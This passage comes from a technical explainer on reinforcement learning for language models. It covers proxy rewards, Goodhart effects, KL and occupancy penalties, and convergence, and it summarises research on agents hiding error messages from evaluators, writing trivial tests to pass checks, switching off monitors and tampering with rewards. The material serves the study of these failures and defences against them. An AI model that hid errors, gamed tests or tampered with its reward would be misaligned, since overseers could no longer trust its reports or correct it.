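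REFUEL also addresses a mismatch in the usual training on only the last turn of recorded conversations. The earlier turns come from another policy, so the model never learns to deal with the consequences of its own messages. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. The table gives average win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, for four methods that use the same kind of squared loss.

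| | Earlier turns from the dataset | Earlier turns from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the last turn only | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Training on any turn | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Each change adds about 2.5 points. The trained model beat the 70-billion-parameter model at the fourth turn (57.2 to 53.0) and the fifth (58.6 to 55.4), but the larger model had the higher average, 61.2. Each win rate comes from 500 test conversations and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the leads at individual turns are uncertain.

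Raters would find it hard to compare single turns of a conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that can either answer directly or ask for more details. A rater can't tell which is better without knowing how the user will reply and how the chatbot will use the reply, so the researchers collect preferences between whole conversations. In their algorithm, MTPO, the Q-value of a message is the probability that the resulting conversation beats an average one from a comparison policy, minus a KL penalty. Because this value averages over the user's possible replies, it doesn't reward a message for getting a lucky reply, as DPO does on single pairs.

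They tested it with small language models as teachers, simulated students, and preferences from Gemini Ultra. Training on judgements of whole conversations beat training on judgements of single turns in 82 per cent of comparisons with 3-billion-parameter models, but in only 55 per cent with 770-million-parameter models. Both methods fitted a reward model to the preferences. MTPO uses the preferences directly, and its best version beat the whole-conversation method in 86 and 71 per cent of comparisons. No humans took part in these tests, and a real person's replies may be less predictable than a simulated student's.

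### What the agent can't see

So far the state has been the transcript, but a good answer may depend on facts that aren't in it, such as what the user wants. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents this by adding to an MDP a set of observations and the probability $O(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. The agent receives the observation but not the state.

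An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief state, a probability $b(s)$ for each hidden state given everything it has observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so it satisfies the Markov property. Dynamic programming therefore works on beliefs, although there are infinitely many even with two hidden states.

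Suppose a vague help-desk request has two equally likely meanings, and that answering the right one earns 9 and the wrong one −1. Guessing earns 4 on average, as in the original table. Suppose also that the assistant can ask a question, which earns −1, and that the reply points to the right meaning 90 per cent of the time. After one question, the assistant's belief in the more likely meaning is 0.9, and answering is worth $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 = 8$. Asking again would be worth only about 7.5, because the extra certainty adds less than the 1 point lost by asking. The best policy therefore asks once and answers, for a total of $-1 + 8 = 7$, compared with 9 for an assistant that could see the user's meaning.

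A language model that reads the full transcript has the information it needs to compute this belief, and the transcript satisfies the Markov property. Training can't take the model above 7, because the missing information isn't in the text, and may leave it below 7, because the network may not infer the right probabilities.

### What the evaluator can't see

The reverse problem arises when the agent sees more than the people who score it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that observes the full state and a human who sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The human forms a belief about the rest and compares episodes by their expected return under that belief. If the learning algorithm ignores the human's partial view, it learns how good an episode looks, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of its true return, $G$. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$,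 the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, rather than the true expected return $J$.

Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the human overestimates a policy's episodes, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the human underestimates them. Lang, Foote and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a truly optimal policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the optimal policy's. It shows overjustification if its $E^-$ is lower but its $J$ is lower too, so that it sacrifices return to reduce the human's underestimation. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

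They prove that a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ must show at least one of these faults compared with any policy that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof can be short, because for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This means that either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

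One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. As a numerical illustration, suppose an installation works half the time. It is worth 6 if it works and −4 if it fails with a visible error. Hiding the error lowers the value of a failure to −5, because nobody can diagnose it. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure and $1-p$ to the agent never having tried, which is worth 0.

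| Policy | True expected return | Return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| show errors | 1 | 1 |
| hide errors | 0.5 | $3 - 2.5p$ |

Training on this feedback teaches the agent to hide errors whenever $p$ is below 0.8. With $p = 0.2$, the evaluator values hiding at 2.5, although its true value is 0.5. If the evaluator knew that this agent always hides errors, $p$ would be 1 and the incentive to hide them would disappear. Lang, Foote and colleagues confirm this in general for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy and the environment exactly, though they call that case unrealistic.

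Their example of overjustification is an agent that turns on long, unwanted logs because succeeding silently would look like doing nothing. They also describe a policy that hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck, so an evaluator's limited view can lead an agent to misrepresent even events it doesn't control.

The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the human chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to believed returns. It also covers DPO. It doesn't show how large the faults are, or how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one.

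Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can help. In four tests with simulated evaluators and small, exactly solvable problems, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth, where the agent could hide errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the comparisons can't show how much the evaluator minds hiding. Letting the evaluator see more would solve this problem, but collecting more of the same feedback wouldn't.

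In this model, what the human sees depends only on the state of the environment. Agents that write their own reports don't fit that assumption, because the human then judges the agent partly on evidence the agent produced. Lang, Foote and colleagues don't analyze that case.

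## What does the theory say when the reward is wrong?

The derivations so far took the reward as given, but developers train on a proxy reward, which only approximates what they want. The proxy can reward the wrong behaviour when an evaluator sees only a log file, a reward model is fitted to too few comparisons, or a test suite has gaps. For some goals, no reward function would be exactly right.

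### Goals that no reward captures

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that some Markov reward function reproduces these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

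Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The preferences must rank every pair of distributions, and they must not run in circles. Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Together these axioms guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. One can turn that into a reward by paying the agent the change in $u$ at each step, but such a reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Then

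$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. This is the usual return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

Reasonable goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a designer wants the help desk to solve as many requests as possible while keeping complaints at or below 1 per cent. Policy A solves 70 per cent of requests with 1 per cent complaints, and policy B solves 90 per cent with 2 per cent complaints, so only A is acceptable. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each request goes to the original policy or to a third one, which solves 50 per cent with no complaints. The mixture with A solves 60 per cent, and the mixture with B solves 70 per cent. Both stay within the complaint limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

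Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that fail for a different reason. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position. A help desk has the same problem if it receives English and German requests equally often and should answer both in the same tone, formal or informal. To express this goal, a reward function must make both consistent policies worth more than either inconsistent one. But each pair of policies uses all four combinations of language and tone once, so the two pairs have the same total value under every reward function, and the consistent policies can't both be better.

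Designers can repair the grid task by including the last direction in the state. The tone example is harder to repair when training language models, because developers usually score one response or conversation at a time. They can use such a score to require a formal tone, but not to require that the model use the same tone with two users, whether formal or not.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether any reward captures a given task in a given finite environment and, if so, finds one. In small random environments, a suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

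### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if a correct reward exists, data may not determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider unlimited comparisons of complete episodes by annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. These comparisons don't determine the reward for transitions that no episode can reach. They also don't determine how the reward is spread over an episode, since potential-based shaping doesn't change the comparisons if all starting states have the same potential. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can also be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the comparisons. These ambiguities don't change the best policy in the environment where the annotators made their comparisons.

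Annotators who never make mistakes provide less information. If they always prefer the better episode, their choices reveal only how the episodes rank. Three outcomes worth 3, 4 and 8 produce the same choices as three worth 3, 7 and 8. But an equal chance of the best and the worst outcome is worth 5.5 on average, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. Bradley-Terry annotators choose the better episode more often when the difference is larger, so the frequencies reveal the size of each difference. These sizes matter for language models even without random transitions, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on them.

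An expert's behaviour determines the reward less precisely, and a reward inferred from it may fail when the environment changes. Suppose the best help-desk policy is to ask questions until the request is clear. A reward of −1 for every question would explain this behaviour. So would a reward of 0 for a question that succeeds and −5 for one that fails, which also averages −1 when questions succeed with probability 0.8. If that probability falls to 0.4, asking until the request is clear is worth 6.5 under the first reward but only 1.5 under the second. Answering at once is worth 4 under both, so the best policy now depends on which reward is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on the next state, data computable from Q-values leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Comparisons of complete episodes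 would distinguish the two rewards in this example, since an extra failed question lowers the total reward by 1 under the first and by 5 under the second.

All these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the people who provide it. Real comparisons cover few of the responses a language model could write, so the learned reward can also be wrong about reachable responses.

### When a higher proxy return can mean a lower true one

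How wrong can a proxy be before it is unsafe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a strict standard. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

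A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in any finite environment, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

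The proof uses the fact that returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Treat the two rewards as vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$, keeping only the directions in which occupancy measures can vary, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. A small move in the direction $d = r_2/|r_2| - r_1/|r_1|$ changes the two returns in proportion to

$$r_1 \cdot d = -|r_1|(1 - \cos\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad r_2 \cdot d = |r_2|(1 - \cos\theta).$$

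Unless $\theta = 0$, the first return falls and the second rises. A policy that gives every action nonzero probability can move slightly in any direction, so the required pair of policies always exists.

A proxy can fail this test even when it has the same best policy as the true reward. Suppose the help desk's proxy subtracts 0.5 for each question instead of 1. With $y$ questions about vague requests and $w$ about clear ones, the true return is $4 + 3y - w$ and the proxy return is $4 + 3.5y - 0.5w$.

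| Policy | $y$ | $w$ | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks about vague requests five times in six | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7.5 |
| always asks about vague requests, plus one needless question on average | 1.25 | 1 | 6.75 | 7.875 |
| always asks about vague requests, never about clear ones | 1.25 | 0 | 7.75 | 8.375 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Training that reached the third policy would do no harm.

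The theorem still holds when the policies are restricted to those with a nearly optimal proxy return, or to nearly deterministic ones. But with a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there are always unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it omits the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

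The authors accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never encounter the relevant policies, and it doesn't measure how much true return could be lost. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five.

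### Why the true return rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. When this happens in training, the true return often rises at first and then falls while the proxy return keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed this pattern in language models trained against a learned reward model.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in roughly the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where some action's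 frequency can't go any lower. It can then only move along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy return, which may lower the true return.

Suppose the help desk's proxy adds a bonus of 1.5 to every question, so the proxy return is $4 + 4.5y + 0.5w$. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is about 36 degrees. A policy with $y = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$ has a true return of 5.3. Following the proxy from there raises both $y$ and $w$ until $y$ reaches its limit of 1.25, where $w = 0.39$ and the true return is 7.36. After that, the only way to raise the proxy return is to ask more questions about clear requests, and each of those questions lowers the true return by 1.

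A designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$ can avoid lowering the true return by stopping when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance in this space falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the next step. The angle between the true reward and that step could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$, so the step is guaranteed not to lower the true return only if $\varphi + \theta \le 90°$, which is the same as $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. In the example, the threshold is about 1.79. The gain is 3.02 before the policy reaches the face and 0.5 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the face.

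The rule allows for every possible true reward within the angle $\theta$, so it often stops too early. For example, if the bonus is 0.5 instead of 1.5 and training starts at $y = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, the rule stops training at a true return of about 6.99. Further training would remove the needless questions and raise the true return to 7.75.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 per cent applies to random rewards, and designers' mistakes may be better or worse than random ones. To use the stopping rule, a designer needs estimates of occupancy measures and a trustworthy bound on $\theta$.

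### Does the KL penalty protect?

A KL penalty works like a softer form of early stopping. Suppose that BB, the response with the highest proxy score in the two-token example, is harmful. Its probability rises from 0.25 under the reference model to 0.427, 0.625 and 0.893 under the best policies for $\beta = 2$, 1 and 0.5. A stronger penalty limits the increase, but the probability stays above 0.25 for every finite $\beta$, so it would be safer not to train at all.

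The penalty protects better against harmful responses that the reference model rarely generates. If such a response has a probability of one in a million and scores 1 point more than all others, the best policy for $\beta = 0.1$ generates it about 2 per cent of the time. For $\beta = 0.002$, which some reasoning experiments use, the best policy generates it almost every time.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result of optimizing a wrong reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return with an arbitrarily small KL divergence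 from that model.

When the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score with little divergence by very occasionally producing an extreme score. Suppose the reference model's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy copies the reference model but exceeds $t = 10^6$ once in 100,000 responses. This raises the average score by more than 10 at a divergence of about 0.0003, and with a larger $t$ the same gain requires even less divergence. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large $t$ is. The policy in the heavy-tailed case behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so the true return hardly changes unless $V$ is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

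They also prove that if the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true return of the best policy grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. The best policy reweights responses by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$. When $X$ and $V$ are independent, the two factors act separately, so $V$ improves as much as it would with a perfect reward, and the error only adds to the divergence. If BB is harmful and has a high score, the error is large where the true reward is low, so $X$ and $V$ are not independent and the result doesn't apply.

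To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. These models therefore don't seem vulnerable to the trick, but light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence about the errors, and the researchers think those errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

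A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, also rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under such training, when errors are heavy-tailed, making each hack more extreme raises the proxy return without increasing the divergence.

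### Penalising where the policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that makes the true return lower than the reference policy's. If BB is harmful and the other responses are equally good, BB's score isn't a proxy, because the correlation is negative.

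Their penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, normalised to sum to 1:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu^\pi(s,a) - \mu^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

One can derive a guarantee in a few lines. Let $\kappa > 0$ be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $\kappa$ times the true reward, plus a constant and an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1 - \kappa^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ changes the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}$. If $\tilde G$ is the gain in proxy return and $G$ the gain in true return, it follows that

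$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - \kappa^2)\,\chi^2}}{\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 when $\chi^2 = 1$, but guarantees no true gain when $\chi^2 = 4$.

Both changes in the proposal matter for an agent that acts over many steps. Suppose an agent can switch off a monitor in the first of 1,000 steps, which the reference policy does 1 per cent of the time. If the agent always does so and otherwise acts like the reference policy, the KL divergence between its action distribution and the reference policy's averages only about 0.005 per step. But the agent spends nearly the whole episode in states where the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time. The KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 4.6, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 99.

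For a single response, the last state and action identify the whole text, so switching to occupancy measures changes little, but the choice of divergence still matters. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures also fails under heavy tails. The policy that raised the average score by more than 10 at a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a $\chi^2$ of about 100 million. In general, $\chi^2$ must be at least the square of the gain, measured in standard deviations of the score under the reference model. If that standard deviation is finite, a policy can't achieve a large gain with a small $\chi^2$.

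Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and the fine-tuning of a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. An extra network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, estimated the divergence. Penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true returns than penalties on actions in all the environments, and $\chi^2$ was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. Developers can't compute the guarantee in practice because they don't know the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so they still have to tune the coefficient by testing the trained policy.

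### Shortening the horizon

Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action that earns nothing itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them because a Q-value includes later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, regardless of what actually happens afterwards.

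For example, a model might first write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward if the program passes. If its programs pass demanding tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests always, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because writing them has a Q-value of 1, compared with 0.6 for demanding tests. MONA instead rewards the first step according to the overseer's opinion of the tests. If the overseer rates the demanding tests at 0.8 and the trivial ones at 0.3, the model learns to write demanding tests. The overseer doesn't have to recognise trivial tests as a hack, as long as they don't look more useful than the demanding ones.

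Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on test-driven programming of this kind, on loan applications where a model could pass on encoded information, and in grid worlds where an agent could interfere with a sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step hacks in these settings, and MONA prevented them. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found in their much simpler environments that shorter-sighted agents suffered less from Goodhart's law.

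Under MONA, the agent can't discover good plans whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. At the help desk, asking has an immediate reward of −1, so without approval a myopic assistant would always answer at once and earn 4 instead of 7.75. An overseer who knows the values of the next states can correct this completely, as a potential equal to $V^*$ does in reward shaping. But suppose the overseer wrongly believes that questions succeed only 10 per cent of the time and that the assistant will answer after one question. The overseer then values asking at $-1 + 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.5$, which is below 4. The assistant keeps answering vague requests without asking, however long it trains, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would discover that asking works. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as a program that prints the expected outputs. And if the overseer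 bases approval on how similar actions turned out, later rewards re-enter the training signal.

### When the agent can reach the reward

In an MDP the reward function is fixed, and the agent's actions can change only the state. In practice, rewards come from sensors, software and people, all of which an agent might influence. Reward tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, in which the corrupted reward is the proxy.

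Ordinary value calculations can favour tampering. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.5 per step by doing its job, which is worth 50. Tampering takes ten steps without reward, after which the agent receives 1 per step forever. Tampering is therefore worth $0.99^{10} \times 100 \approx 90$, so the best policy is to tamper.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and look for designs that give an agent no incentive to do either. To remove the incentive for the first kind, they propose that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. In the example, the agent would stop doing its job after tampering, so the current function would give those steps no reward, and tampering would be worth 0 instead of 90. However,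 such an agent has to predict the results of its plans. A model-free method instead reinforces whatever behavior leads to a higher recorded reward, so an agent that tampers by accident during training becomes more likely to tamper again.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a practical distinction between a flawed reward and an environment with gaps that let an agent bypass the task. Designers have to rewrite the reward in the first case and close the gaps in the second. The authors add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. An evaluation's scoring program can be part of both. If an agent can alter that program, it no longer fits a model that assumes the agent cannot change the reward function.

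## Does the theory of optimal policies describe the trained model?

Most of the formulas so far describe the best policy for some objective. Developers instead have a network trained for a limited number of updates, which people then use on prompts that were not in the training data.

Suppose developers train a help-desk model only on English requests, and the optimal policy is to ask about a vague request until it is clear. Training might stop at a model that asks only 90 per cent of the time. Customers may also write in German. The objective averages over the starting distribution $\rho$, and German requests have $\rho(x) = 0$, so an optimal policy can answer them in any way. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each request, training would not change the German entries. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on English requests will probably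 change its German answers too, but we can't predict how from theorems about optimal policies.

Several results in earlier sections apply only to optimal policies, such as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the agreement of the token-level and sequence-level views about which policies are best, and the theorem that if the policy an evaluator likes best isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification. Other results hold for any policy, such as the policy gradient theorem and the identity that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best penalised value by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. By this identity, with $\beta = 0.002$, a policy only 0.01 below the best value can have a divergence of 5 from $\pi^*$, so it may score nearly as well as $\pi^*$ but behave very differently.

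### Why the starting model matters

Policy gradient methods learn only from responses that the model itself writes. If a behaviour appears in 0.5 per cent of responses, the probability of seeing it at least once in 64 samples is $1 - 0.995^{64} \approx 0.27$. If it appears in 3.5 per cent, the probability is about 0.90.

Rare behaviour also becomes more common only slowly once the model has found it. Suppose a behaviour that earns 1 has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and everything else earns 0. The expected return is $p$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. If $\theta$ changes at a rate equal to this gradient, $p$ grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is tiny when $p$ is small. Going from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent takes about six times as long as going from 3.5 per cent to 50 per cent, and nearly half of the longer time passes before the probability doubles to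 1 per cent. A training curve would show a long plateau and then a sudden rise.

The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues fits this pattern, because the model that started at about 3.5 per cent learned the quotation after a plateau of 40 steps. They also tried a dense reward, which gives more partial credit when fewer single-character edits are needed to turn the response into the quotation. In a second task, a model had to solve one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and the dense reward gave credit for five intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of successful responses.

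| Model and task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

The second row shows how far a trained model can be from the optimum. Even under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the sparse reward would produce the quotation 99 per cent of the time from that starting point. The starting probability doesn't fully explain the results. The models in the first and last rows both began near 4 per cent, but with a sparse reward one reached 99.9 per cent and the other stalled at 10.2 per cent. The models and tasks differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

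The results of Clay and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. Dense rewards worked for a behaviour that the model already produced once in 200 attempts. But Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and didn't learn it under either reward. None of the models that they had first fine-tuned to avoid the target learned it either. On the AIME problem, one of these models raised its average dense reward to about 0.6 without ever giving the correct answer, 117. The reward scheme gives exactly 0.6 for the near miss 118, and also for completing all five steps with a wrong final answer.

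### What the convergence theorems require

Policy gradients do have convergence guarantees. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study discounted MDPs in which the policy has one parameter for each state and action and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. They prove that the ordinary policy gradient, with probabilities computed from logits, converges to the best policy in the limit, but they give no rate. With an added term that keeps probabilities away from zero, they bound the number of updates by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the effective horizon, the accuracy and the mismatch coefficient

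$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is the fraction of (discounted) time that the best policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a training episode starts there. They also show that every method using only the plain gradient depends on how well the starting states cover the states the best policy visits, even with exact gradients. For a language model, episodes start at prompts, so $\mu(s) = 0$ for every unfinished response, which makes $D_\infty$ infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. Starting some episodes from partly finished solutions would improve coverage.

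The ordinary policy gradient can also be extremely slow when coverage is good. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct an MDP with at most three actions per state, a uniform starting distribution and a uniform initial policy. For small enough step sizes $\eta$, reaching an average error of 0.07 takes at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\, |\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

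updates, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The states form a chain in which each one can't learn the right action until earlier ones have learned theirs. If a state takes $T$ updates, the state two places further along the chain takes on the order of $T^{1.5}$. Ignoring constants, a wait of 1,000 updates becomes 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

The natural policy gradient avoids this problem by rescaling each update so that small probabilities don't slow it down. In the example with a single behaviour, $p$ then grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, and starting from 0.5 per cent takes only 1.6 times as long as starting from 3.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, or 20,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, however many states there are. Li and colleagues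 see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO, which descends from the natural gradient. But the guarantee assumes that the advantages are known exactly. PPO has to estimate them from samples, so rescaling can't help if a good response is never sampled.

None of these theorems covers a neural network that shares parameters among states. The slow example is also a worst case, so it shows that convergence can't be taken for granted, but not how long a language model will take to converge.

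### Random rewards

The trained model differs most clearly from the optimum when it is trained with random rewards. If the reward is a random number that doesn't depend on the response, all policies have the same expected return, and the expected policy gradient is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change it. With a KL penalty, the reference model is the only optimal policy. The theory of optimal policies therefore gives no reason for the model to change.

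Clay and colleagues found large changes when they trained OLMo 3, after its supervised fine-tuning, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and instruction following, the randomness of the model's outputs jumped after about 400 steps, and its scores on all three benchmarks collapsed. On 100 maths prompts, the outputs became slightly less random. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from about 65 to 62 per cent.

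By contrast, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 maths prompts improved its maths scores, which replicates an earlier finding. With 10,000 general chat prompts, the model improved very little on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. Clay and colleagues explain that a model samples its most probable responses most often, so those responses receive the most reward by chance. On a narrow set of prompts, this would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its usual answers are right.

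This explanation is incomplete, because likely responses also collect the most negative advantages by chance, and on average these cancel the positive ones. A systematic drift must come from something the average leaves out, such as noise accumulating over many updates or the clipping in the training algorithm. The narrow and broad sets also differed in subject and number of prompts, so the experiments can't show which of these differences matters. They do show that a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same rise.

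### Does training add abilities?

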